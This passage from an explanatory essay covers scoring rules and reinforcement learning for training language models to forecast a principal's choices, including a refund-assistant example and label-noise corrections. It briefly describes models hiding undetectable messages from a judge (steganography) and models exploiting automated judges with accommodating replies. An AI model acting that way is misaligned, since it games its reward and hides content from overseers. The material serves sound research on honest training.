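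Ye and colleagues found the same fault in a larger model on questions with several possible outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division, to search old news and forecast events from a prediction market. Its Brier penalty, which can range from 0 to 2, was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it after training with the Brier reward, and 0.779 and 0.687 after training with the log reward. The untrained model scored 0.731 in their main evaluation, so training with the division appears to have made the probabilities worse. The division made no significant difference to accuracy with either reward.

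A longer run without the division reduced the penalty from 0.731 to 0.626. Most of the measured gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same sets of articles, the trained model's forecasts were better by about 0.06. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016.

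The division also complicates earlier evidence on whether a model can learn probabilities from single outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and drew a yes or no with that probability. A small Qwen model trained only on the draws gave the original answer about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for a model scored on the answer itself and about 67.5% for one rewarded only for correct formatting. In a separate experiment on real events, models trained on final outcomes came to forecast 50% for everything. Levy attributed this to noise, but in a note added in October 2026 regretted keeping the division and judged that it had weakened the outcome-based results. With the division, the original answer was no longer the best report for a model trained on the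 draws, so the maths comparison can't separate the effect of noise from that of the algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec's simulated model did learn the right rates from one outcome per question, with about 500 questions in each category.

### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

Dropping the division restores the incentive but doesn't make all proper rules equally good for training. Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper rewards using *Dr. GRPO*, a version of GRPO that omits the division. The model predicted whether events in the news would happen within 7 to 90 days. For each training question, it wrote eight forecasts from articles published before a cutoff date. Training ran for 200 steps.

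Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, the team used two rules from the *beta family*, which concentrate on a chosen range of decision thresholds. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to thresholds around 1/8, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds around 1/2. The table shows results on the test questions, with five forecasts per question.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average tokens per answer |
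|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who reported 0.285 every time would have had a Brier penalty of 0.204. All five trained models improved significantly on the untrained one. The differences among the best four are much smaller than that improvement.

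The scoring rules all give the true probability the best expected score, but they penalize errors differently, so they train models differently. Dr. GRPO reinforces an answer in proportion to how far its score is above the group's average, so the size of the penalty for each kind of error determines which errors training corrects first. A model that reports 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05 and one that reports 0.46 when it is 0.5 are both off by 0.04, so both lose 0.0016 on average on the Brier score. On the log score, the first loses 0.041 on average, about thirteen times the second's 0.003. Log training therefore puts much more pressure on errors near 0 and 1. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 0.5 and gives a threshold of 0.1 less than a thousandth of the weight it gives to 0.5. Most of the events in this dataset didn't happen, so many good forecasts are low, and Beta(8,8) gives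 little reward for distinguishing 5% from 10%. That probably explains much of its poor calibration.

Turtel and colleagues also split each model's improvement into three parts. *Bias* is the tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. *Information* is how closely the forecasts follow what happens. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as different numbers on repeated attempts at the same question. The figures below are estimated reductions in the Brier penalty, as percentages of the untrained model's penalty. A negative figure means the model got worse in that respect.

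| Training reward | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models had almost the same Brier penalty, but the log-trained model gave steadier forecasts, while the Brier-trained one was better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. A refund assistant that acts on a single forecast would benefit from steadiness, because otherwise two identical requests could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the shop can average several forecasts per request, much of the noise cancels and the Brier-trained model's extra information matters more. This breakdown into noise and information depends on a statistical model of how forecasts arise, and its totals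 differ from the observed improvements by one to two percentage points.

The team repeated only the log and Brier runs, with three random seeds each, and the Brier-trained model lost its tiny lead in Brier penalty. The average penalty was 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training. Log training kept its lead in average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although one of its three runs, at 0.063, was worse than the best Brier run, at 0.059. The difference in information and noise persisted in the repeated runs.

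The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much per answer as the spherical one, so the runs used different amounts of computation despite having the same number of steps, which makes the rules harder to compare. All five runs also shared one set of training settings, which may have suited some rules better than others. The study supports choosing a rule by testing it on the task at hand, and gives some reason to start with the log score if calibration matters most.

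### KL penalties

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the model it started from. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) writes the resulting objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two models, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β). The starting model acts like a prior belief and the reward like evidence.

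The KL penalty, weighted by β, pulls honest reports towards the starting model's reports. Suppose the starting model's reports on one kind of request are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the owner approves 70% of those requests. With a Brier reward and β = 0.001, the best policy's reports average 0.69. With β = 0.1 they average 0.53, because the extra reward from moving closer to 0.7 is too small to offset the larger penalty.

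Turtel and colleagues left out the penalty for this reason. A small penalty seems to do little harm, since Bereket and Leskovec kept one with a coefficient of 0.001 in the gene experiment and every algorithm without the division still had a calibration error of 0.04 or less. In ordinary training on human preferences, the penalty stops the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). It may also be less necessary here, because forecasts are scored against the owner's actual answer instead of by a learned reward model.

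### Clipping and unreadable answers

PPO and GRPO usually use *clipping*, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the probability of any word. Clipping slightly biases each update, so it could in principle distort the forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec tested this on the simulated questions by training ten times on each batch, with either a loose limit of 0.2 or a very tight one of 0.001. Under both limits, GRPO's calibration error was 0.005 without the division and 0.239 with it, so clipping did not cause or fix the overconfidence.

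The log score has no lower bound, so a forecast of 0 for something that then happens would receive an infinite penalty. Clipping prevents this, but some ways of clipping remove the incentive for honesty. Turtel and colleagues raised every forecast below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered every forecast above 0.999 to 0.999 before scoring it. Honest reports remain optimal under this method, although all forecasts beyond the same limit receive the same score. In their log-score runs, Ye and colleagues instead applied a floor of 0.001 only to the probability given to what happened, and they proved that this makes the score improper. For example, if the owner refuses one request in 2,000, a report of 0 for refusal scores the same as an honest report when she refuses and slightly better when she approves.

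The loss is tiny at that level but grows as the floor rises. Levy capped the log penalty at −5. If a trainer applied that cap to forecasts of single choices, a model would score best by reporting 0 for any choice with a probability below about one in 55. That includes the case Yudkowsky worried about, a vital remark that an overseer makes in one round out of a hundred. The Brier score is bounded, so it doesn't need a floor.

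A model may also give an answer with no usable number. The trainer has to give such an answer some score, and if that score is too generous, the model gains by failing to give a forecast. On a request with a 70% chance of approval, an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, so a fixed penalty of 0.1 for unreadable answers would make them score better than honesty. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system for training forecasting agents on live events, therefore gives unreadable answers the worst possible Brier reward, −1. Turtel and colleagues used the same figure for the Brier score. For the log score they used −8, which is just below the worst score a readable forecast could get.

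Ye and colleagues proved that formatting penalties leave the best forecasts unchanged as long as a model can forecast optimally while passing every formatting check. The penalties can still dominate individual updates. In a group with seven log scores of about −0.6 and one unreadable answer scored at −8, the average falls to about −1.5, so the algorithm reinforces all seven readable forecasts, good and bad. This matters little once unreadable answers are rare. They made up at most 0.27% of the test answers from any model Turtel and colleagues compared.

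### Confidence in the model's own answers

Damani and colleagues used the same training method with their reward for correctness and honest confidence, but left out the division and the KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions, some with the necessary evidence removed. On a related test set, a model rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, and adding the Brier term reduced it to 0.03. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 63.0% without the term and 62.1% with it.

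The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. Across six other datasets, the average calibration error was 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness, 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.21 for the model whose reward included the Brier term. An error of 0.21 is still large. A refund assistant that gives honest probabilities on ordinary requests could be badly calibrated on a request about a product the shop has never sold.

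### From events to a principal's choices

The gene and news experiments tested forecasts of events, not of a principal's choices. The mathematics of the division also applies to those choices, as long as the outcome is uncertain given what the model sees and does not depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample. The second condition holds if the principal answers without seeing the forecast. Bereket and Leskovec list human preferences among the uncertain outcomes their result should matter for, and some developers already train automated judges on preference labels with similar rewards.

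The harm depends on how predictable the principal is. Pushing the reported probability to 1 makes it wrong by 5 percentage points if she approves 95% of a certain kind of request, and by 45 points if she approves 55%. The division does the most harm on the requests where she is least predictable, which are also the ones where an assistant has the most reason to ask her.

The comparison of scoring rules is a weaker guide. Turtel and colleagues' questions had yes-or-no outcomes, and only 27% of the training events happened. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities and performed reasonably there, but for requests with a 70% approval rate, most of that weight would be in the wrong part of the range. The news also supplied thousands of outcomes without anyone having to make decisions just for training, whereas every extra judgment takes the shop owner's time. All these rewards also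 assume that the outcome matches one item on a fixed list, but a reply in her own words may not match any of them.

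## How can a score be given when the choice is a piece of text?

Suppose the shop owner answers each refund request in her own words. If the assistant's vocabulary has 32,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), there are about 10²²⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens, too many for a forecast to list a probability for each. The log score still works because it depends only on the probability of the reply she wrote, and a language model can calculate that for any text.

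### Next-token training as a log score

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token that could come next, given the request and the words so far. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the reply's probability is their product, 0.18. Its log score is the sum of their logarithms, about −1.7. Ordinary next-token training raises this sum for texts that people wrote, so it is log-score training on whole texts. As with yes-or-no choices, one reply per request is enough for training.

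The Brier and spherical scores are harder to use here because they also depend on the probabilities of all the replies the owner didn't write. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring each token separately, which requires summing only over the vocabulary instead of over all possible texts. The total is still strictly proper, because correct probabilities at every step multiply to the correct probability for every text. In the paper's experiments, replacing the log score with these rules improved the models' translations and summaries.

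Developers usually train a model on a lot of mostly human text, then turn it into an assistant. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after the second step, asking each to write a person's next message in a conversation. They measured the overlap between the human and model messages on a scale where 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. On Reddit threads and two collections of chatbot conversations, the larger models scored 0.95 to 0.97 before the second step and substantially less after. In a trip-planning task, the assistant versions mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for real people. The overlap measure pools messages from many conversations, so a high score doesn't show that a model can predict what one particular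 person would write.

### Retrodiction and adversarial imitation

Jessica Taylor's 2016 Arbital article *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways to train a model to imitate a person's written answers. In *adversarial imitation*, one model (the imitator) writes an answer and another (the distinguisher) judges whether the imitator or a person wrote it. The imitator is rewarded when the distinguisher attributes its answer to a person. In *retrodiction*, the imitator produces a probability distribution over answers, and its reward is the log of the probability it gave to the person's answer.

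Taylor's first example is a person who always solves Sudoku puzzles and an imitator that can't. A distinguisher can detect the imitator by checking its completed grids against the rules, which shows the trainers that the imitation is failing. A log score makes the failure harder to notice, because even a perfect model's average score depends on how unpredictable the person's answers are, which the trainers usually don't know. An average of −30 could come from a perfect model of someone who writes varied emails, or from a poor model guessing at a puzzle with one solution.

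In her second example, people produce photos of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photos that contain hidden messages (*steganography*). A distinguisher that can't detect the messages will accept the photos, even though the difference from human photos could matter. Retrodiction penalizes the messages even if nobody can detect them. If the imitator puts half its probability on photos with messages, and people never make such photos, only half is left for the photos people do make. That lowers its score by log 2, or about 0.69, in every case.

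Another advantage of adversarial imitation is that whenever an efficient program can imitate the person, the imitator can get a good score by doing what that program does. Retrodiction doesn't guarantee this, because producing an answer can be easier than calculating its probability. For example, a program can easily imitate someone who multiplies two large random primes and writes down the product. But to calculate the probability of a given number, it would have to find out whether that number is such a product, which is much harder. Language models that reason before answering have this problem, but those that answer immediately don't, because they calculate a probability for each token anyway.

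### Models that reason before they answer

A model could write many different pieces of reasoning before its reply. The probability of reply y is the average of p(y | x, z) over every piece of reasoning z that it might write, and there are far too many to add up. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, sample some reasoning instead, and give each piece the reward

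r(z) = log p(y | x, z),

where y is what the person actually said. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. This is *Jensen's inequality*, and it gives

average of log p(y | x, z) ≤ log of the average of p(y | x, z) = log p(y | x).

The average reward is therefore a lower bound on the log score of the reply. Suppose the model writes each of two pieces of reasoning half the time, and the owner's actual reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The reply's overall probability is 0.25, so its log score is −1.39, while the average reward is −1.61.

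The bound changes how the model should reason, but not which distribution of replies is best. For any one piece of reasoning, the reward is the ordinary log score of the forecast that follows it, so it is highest on average when that forecast matches the true distribution. Suppose the owner approves 70% of a certain kind of request. One model's reasoning settles on approval 70% of the time and refusal 30% of the time, and the model then gives whichever it settled on a probability of 0.99. Its replies would have almost the right frequencies, but its average reward would be −1.94. A model whose reasoning always ended with 0.7 for approval would earn −0.61. The reward therefore favors reasoning that weighs the evidence without settling on a choice.

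Gandhi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on everyday written dialogues. They reinforced reasoning that made the real reply more probable, and trained the model directly to write that reply after the reasoning. For comparison, they trained other versions with a reward from an automated judge, which graded how closely a generated reply matched the real one in meaning and information. Two people compared generated replies with real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which were which.

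| Training | Log probability of the real reply | Generated reply preferred to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Direct training on real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model became worse at predicting people. The model learned to write long, overly accommodating replies that the judge scored highly, and reasoning made this worse. The 2.5-point gap between the two best methods may be due to chance, since there were only 100 conversations.

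Reasoning seems to help less when answers are long. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained small models on mathematics with the log-probability reward. On problems with short answers, a Llama model reached an average log probability of −0.79 with reasoning, compared with −0.97 for direct training without it. On written proofs, its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, and it performed the same as with direct training. Attempts to keep the reasoning long either hurt performance or failed to beat direct training.

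They also tested the plain probability of the reference answer as a reward, without the logarithm. On the short problems, this gave about the same accuracy as the log-probability reward, but the average log probability was much worse, at −1.97. As with one minus absolute error, a model maximizes its expected reward by putting all its probability on the most likely answer. On proofs, the Llama model learned almost nothing from this reward, because the probability of reproducing a long text exactly is close to zero regardless of the reasoning.

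### Dividing by length

Long texts have very low probabilities, so developers sometimes divide the log probability by the number of tokens. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe this as weighting examples differently. The division changes which forecast scores best unless all the possible replies to a request have the same length.

Let q(y) be the true probability that the owner writes y, p(y) the model's probability, and |y| the length of y in tokens. The expected reward is the sum, over all replies, of

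(q(y) / |y|) × log p(y).

Let Z be the sum of q(y)/|y| over all replies. The expected reward then equals Z times the sum of [q(y) / (Z|y|)] × log p(y). The terms in square brackets add up to 1, so this is a constant times the expected log score in a world where those terms are the true probabilities. Since the log score is strictly proper, the best forecast is

p(y) = q(y) / (Z|y|).

Suppose the owner approves with a standard 10-token message half the time and refuses with a standard 40-token explanation the other half. Dividing each probability of 0.5 by the message's length gives 0.05 and 0.0125, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2. The trained model would put 80% on approval only because approvals are shorter. Dividing every log probability by the same constant, such as the average length across the dataset, would avoid this.

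### Rewarding replies that could pass for the person's

The same person might answer the same message in many ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, argue that a user simulator should therefore write anything the person could plausibly have said, without having to match the one reply on record. They show an automated judge the person's earlier messages, the real reply and a simulated one. The judge rates which reply the person wrote, from 1 (clearly the real one) to 7 (clearly the simulated one). If s is the rating, the *Turing reward* is

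(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap at 5 means that the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human than the actual person. It did this in early experiments, when it learned to exploit the judge.

Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B directly on real replies, then continued with one of three rewards: the Turing reward, a judge's rating of similarity to the real reply, or the log probability divided by length. They used conversations with chatbots and Reddit discussions. An automated judge from a different developer rated the log-probability version below the other two, so Wang and colleagues left it out of the test with people. This isn't strong evidence against the log score, because they had changed Gandhi and colleagues' method. They divided by length, and they dropped the part that trains the model directly on the real reply because they found training more stable without it.

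In the human test, 360 participants saw a person's earlier messages and two replies, and chose which reply they thought that person had written. Each figure below comes from 600 choices and has a margin of error of four to six points.

| Training | Simulated reply chosen, chat | Simulated reply chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Direct training only | 49% | 41% |

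On chat, the model trained with the Turing reward had its replies chosen significantly more often than the models trained with the similarity reward or by direct training. On Reddit, the models trained with the Turing and similarity rewards both performed near chance, and only the directly trained model was clearly worse.

If simulated replies were indistinguishable from real ones, participants would choose them 50% of the time, so a higher figure isn't always a better imitation. At 57%, participants can tell the two apart to some extent but mistake the simulated reply for the real one more often than not. Kang and colleagues make this point about an earlier test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time.

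They also explain why such a reward need not produce the right variety of replies. The simulator's expected reward is the average of the rewards for its replies, weighted by how often it writes each one, so it can't exceed the reward for the best single reply. Suppose the owner approves 70% of requests, and the judge rates a typical approval 5 and a typical refusal 4 because refusals are less common. The Turing rewards are 0.67 and 0.5. A simulator with the owner's 70/30 mix would earn 0.62 on average, while one that always approved would earn 0.67. The cap can leave several replies tied for best, but it doesn't reward the simulator for using them in the right proportions.

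Wang and colleagues' objection to matching a single reply applies to the similarity reward but not to the log score, which rewards predicting the true probabilities even when each request has only one reply.

To fix this, Kang and colleagues keep retraining the judge on both real and simulated replies. Suppose the principal approves 70% of the time, the simulator always approves, and the judge sees equal numbers of real and simulated replies. An approval then has a 0.7/1.7, or 41%, chance of being real, while a refusal is certain to be real. Once the judge has learned this, the simulator can score better by refusing more often. This incentive disappears only when the simulator refuses 30% of the time, because approvals and refusals are then equally likely to be real or simulated. This is adversarial imitation again, so the simulator still isn't penalized for differences that the judge can't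 detect, such as hidden messages.

A fixed judge can work well when one answer is best. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small model earned rewards for answers that a stronger model mistook for its own. The small model's accuracy rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on four kinds of question, including maths and programming, although it never saw a correct answer. But a principal who answers the same question in different ways has no single best answer for the model to find.

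### Scores computed from samples

Some models can produce samples but can't calculate the probability of a given one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*. It generates a list of numbers, which a second network decodes into several tokens at once. They evaluate it by estimating a form of the Brier score from two samples, where higher is better. The model gets one point for each sample that matches the real text and loses one point if the samples match each other.

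If the owner approves 70% of requests, an assistant that always approved would average 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 on this score. If the assistant instead approved 70% of the time, each of its two samples would match her choice 58% of the time, and the samples would match each other equally often, so it would average 2 × 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58. Because the score penalizes repetition, approving at the owner's own 70% rate gives the highest average.

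Arabi and colleagues trained their coin-flipping model on a similar principle. Each sample's reward is twice the difference between the target probability of its outcome and that outcome's frequency among the other samples in the group. They couldn't give the whole group one shared reward for having the right mix, because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group.

Exact matches are too rare to be useful for long texts, since two emails can make the same offer in different words. *Energy scores* use distances instead. The model's text and the real text are each turned into a list of numbers, and the score is

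(average distance between two samples) − 2 × (average distance from a sample to the real text).

The first part rewards variety and the second rewards closeness to what the person wrote. If approval is 1 and refusal is 0, the score equals minus twice the Brier penalty. It averages −0.42 for the 70/30 assistant and −0.60 for one that always approves. Energy scores are strictly proper for the distribution of the lists of numbers. The second network recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens from Shao, Li and colleagues' lists, so the conversion loses little. *ESP* (2026) uses the same kind of score to train a system that generates actions, with several samples from the system and one observed action for each situation.

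### Matching only some features

A designer may care more about some aspects of the owner's replies than others. Taylor's Arbital article *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* suggests *moment matching*, which reproduces the averages of chosen features. In her example, a person answers questions with numbers. The predictor gives a bell curve for each question, trainers score the curve by the log probability it assigns to the person's number, and the system imitates the person by drawing from the curve. This matches the mean and spread of the numbers but nothing else. If the owner offers half her customers no discount and the other half 20%, the best bell curve is centered on 10%, a discount she never offers.

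*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A frozen copy of the model turns each text into thousands of features, and training brings the average features of generated texts close to those of real ones. Each sample's reward rises with its similarity to the real text and falls with its similarity to the other samples. A small Qwen model trained this way solved 54.8% of programming problems, compared with 48.3% after ordinary next-token training. It also gave the real solutions higher probability, even though next-token training directly optimizes that probability.

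Scores of this kind are proper, but they are strictly proper only if the features are rich enough that matching their averages means matching the whole distribution. Suppose the owner approves 70% of requests and apologizes only when she refuses. If the only features are whether a reply approves and whether it apologizes, a model could get a perfect score by approving 70% of the time and apologizing in a random 30% of its replies. It would then approve with an apology in 21% of its replies and refuse without one in another 21%. Adding a feature for "refuses and apologizes" would fix this particular fault.

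Taylor proposes adding the feature score to the log probability of the person's answer, and Jelassi and colleagues do this in some of their runs. The sum is strictly proper because the log score is. A designer could also sort the owner's replies into approvals and refusals and apply an ordinary scoring rule to those two outcomes. That is enough if the assistant only has to decide whether to pay, but it doesn't train the assistant to write the reply. Taylor warns that the system may be acting dangerously wherever a selective score lets it depart from what a person would do.

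## What does the model learn when the human judgments are noisy?

The scores described so far all treat the recorded answer as the owner's choice. But she sometimes clicks the wrong button, misreads a request, or answers the same request differently a week later. What a model learns from her record depends on the kind of noise in it. *Sampling noise* is chance variation from seeing only one or a few judgments per case. *Report noise* consists of slips, inattention and misreading that make a recorded judgment differ from the one the person meant to give. *Systematic error* is a mistake that people make in the same direction, so collecting more judgments doesn't remove it.

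Sampling noise does the least harm, because a strictly proper score has the same best report whether the trainer sees one answer per request or many. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, use the same property to grade home exams, where students report their own competence and the teacher retests a few of them. A student's retest score may vary from day to day, but proper scoring rules can still make honest reporting her best strategy as long as her retest scores average out to her competence.

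Sampling noise slows learning. If the owner approves 70% of one kind of request, the approval rate in ten answers typically differs from that figure by about 14 percentage points, and the rate in a thousand answers by about 1.4. The size of the error therefore depends on how many judgments the trainer can collect.

### Slips change the best forecast

Suppose the owner means to approve 90% of a certain kind of request, but 10% of the time she clicks the opposite of what she means. The record shows an approval if she means to approve and doesn't slip, or if she means to refuse and does:

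0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

More generally, if she means to approve a share q of requests and slips at a rate ε, the recorded approval rate is

r = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for people who compare pairs of answers from a language model. Here, a strictly proper score gives the best expected score to a forecast of 0.82, because that is how often approvals appear in the record. The model therefore learns how often the owner will click "approve", which differs from how often she means to approve.

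Slips pull every forecast towards one half. If the principal meant to approve a request 90% of the time but had a 15% slip rate, the forecast would fall from 0.9 to 0.78, and an assistant that pays only above 0.8 would refuse the request. The distortion is worse for rare choices. With a 10% slip rate, the forecast for a request she means to approve 1% of the time is 10.8%, and she meant only about one in twelve of the recorded approvals.

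In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two video clips a person would prefer. Their basic formula gave a probability close to 1 when one clip was much better, but people make some errors even on obvious comparisons, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. A random answer matches the intended one half the time, so this amounts to a slip rate of 5%. The assumption also limits how much a single misclick can affect training. If the network gives a preference a probability of 0.0001 and the rater records it anyway, the log score is −9.2 without the assumption and about −3.0 with it.

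The same method works for the refund assistant. The model states the probability p that the owner means to approve a refund. The trainer converts p into the probability that the record shows an approval, ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and scores that converted forecast. Unless ε is exactly one half, each p gives a different converted forecast, so the model gets the best expected score by setting p to the share of refunds she means to approve.

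### Surrogate scoring rules

Trainers can also correct the score instead of the forecast. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, look for a score that can be computed from the noisy record and has the same average as a proper score computed from the intended choice.

Let e₁ be the chance that an intended approval appears in the record as a refusal, and e₀ the chance that an intended refusal appears as an approval. Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be an ordinary proper score, and let φ(p, 1) and φ(p, 0) be the new scores after a recorded approval and a recorded refusal. For the averages to match, φ has to satisfy

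(1 − e₁)φ(p, 1) + e₁φ(p, 0) = S(p, 1)

e₀φ(p, 1) + (1 − e₀)φ(p, 0) = S(p, 0).

The first line covers requests the owner means to approve, and the second covers requests she means to refuse. Solving the two equations gives

φ(p, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(p, 1) − e₁S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

φ(p, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(p, 0) − e₀S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

If the principal slips 10% of the time in each direction, recording a refusal when she meant to approve or an approval when she meant to refuse, the corrected score is 1.125 S(p, 1) − 0.125 S(p, 0) for a recorded approval and 1.125 S(p, 0) − 0.125 S(p, 1) for a recorded refusal. Approvals make up 82% of the record, so S(p, 1) gets an average weight of 0.82 × 1.125 − 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.9 and S(p, 0) gets 0.1, matching the proportions she intended. On this record, the ordinary Brier penalty is lower for a report of 0.82 (0.148) than for 0.9 (0.154), but the corrected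 penalty is lower for 0.9 (0.090) than for 0.82 (0.096).

The correction makes individual scores vary more. It divides the gap between the scores for a recorded approval and a recorded refusal by 1 − e₁ − e₀, so the variance grows with the inverse square of that number. The table shows the variance of the corrected Brier penalty for a report of 0.9, when the owner means to approve 90% of requests and the two error rates are equal.

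| Slip rate | Recorded approval rate | Variance of the corrected penalty | Relative to no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.148 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.898 | 16 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 15.9 | 276 |

A trainer needs 2.6 times as many judgments at a slip rate of 10%, and 276 times as many at 45%, to estimate an average score as well as with no slips. At 50%, each recorded judgment is a coin flip and the formula divides by zero. Liu and Chen show that the record carries no information whenever e₁ and e₀ add up to 1, even if neither is one half. For example, if 70% of intended approvals turn into refusals and 30% of intended refusals turn into approvals, 30% of the recorded judgments will be approvals whatever the owner intends.

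The same formula, with equal error rates, appears in a robust version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. In experiments in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), the robust version did significantly better than both ordinary DPO and a simpler adjustment for noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

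Correcting the log score in this way can reward memorization. After a recorded approval, the corrected score contains the term −0.125 log(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. This does no harm on average, because recorded refusals bring even larger losses. But a model that memorizes which training requests were recorded as approved can raise its score on those requests without limit while avoiding the losses. Converting the forecast, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't have this problem, because the score of the converted forecast can never rise above zero.

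### Why single judgments can't reveal the slip rate

Both corrections need the slip rate, and a wrong value makes the corrected forecast wrong. Suppose the owner would approve 90% of cases without slips but slips 5% of the time, so 86% of the recorded judgments are approvals. If the trainer assumes a 10% slip rate, the corrected forecast is 0.95 instead of 0.9.

A record with one answer per request isn't enough to estimate how often the owner slips and gives the opposite of the answer they meant. An approval rate of 82% fits an owner who means to approve 90% of requests and slips 10% of the time, one who means to approve 82% and never slips, and one who means to approve everything and slips 18% of the time. Collecting more single answers would make the estimate of the approval rate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

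Asking the principal about the same request twice helps distinguish slips from randomness in her choice. If she has a fixed choice for each request and slips independently 10% of the time, her two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. If she never slips but her choice is random, with an 82% chance of approval each time, her answers differ in 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 30% of pairs.

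But repetition only measures how consistent her answers are. Suppose an owner decides afresh each time, means to approve with a probability of 0.9, and slips 10% of the time. She would also disagree with herself in 30% of pairs, the same rate as the owner who never slips. To estimate a slip rate from the disagreements, the trainer has to assume that what she means stays fixed between the two answers and that her slips are independent. If the same confusing form misleads her both times, her answers agree and the error stays hidden.

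When slips are more common in one direction than the other, two answers per request are too few to determine the error rates. An owner who means to approve 92% of requests, turns 11% of those into refusals by mistake, and never slips the other way would also show 82% approvals and 18% disagreement. Liu and Chen use a third answer. They compare how often one answer is an approval, how often two are both approvals, and how often all three are, and prove that these rates determine both error rates, provided the trainer knows whether intended approvals are in the majority. Further answers add no new equations. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof that two noisy labels per case are insufficient, and *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) notes that the result requiring three labels assumes each one is informative. In practice, the third answer may add little information. All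 three answers would be approvals 65.6% of the time for the owner with equal slips and 65.0% for the other, so it would take a lot of data to tell them apart.

### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognize. On controversial comparisons, people departed from their own most common answer 10% to 18% of the time. Two answers from the same person differ more often than that. If someone departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, 18% of pairs of her answers to the same comparison will differ.

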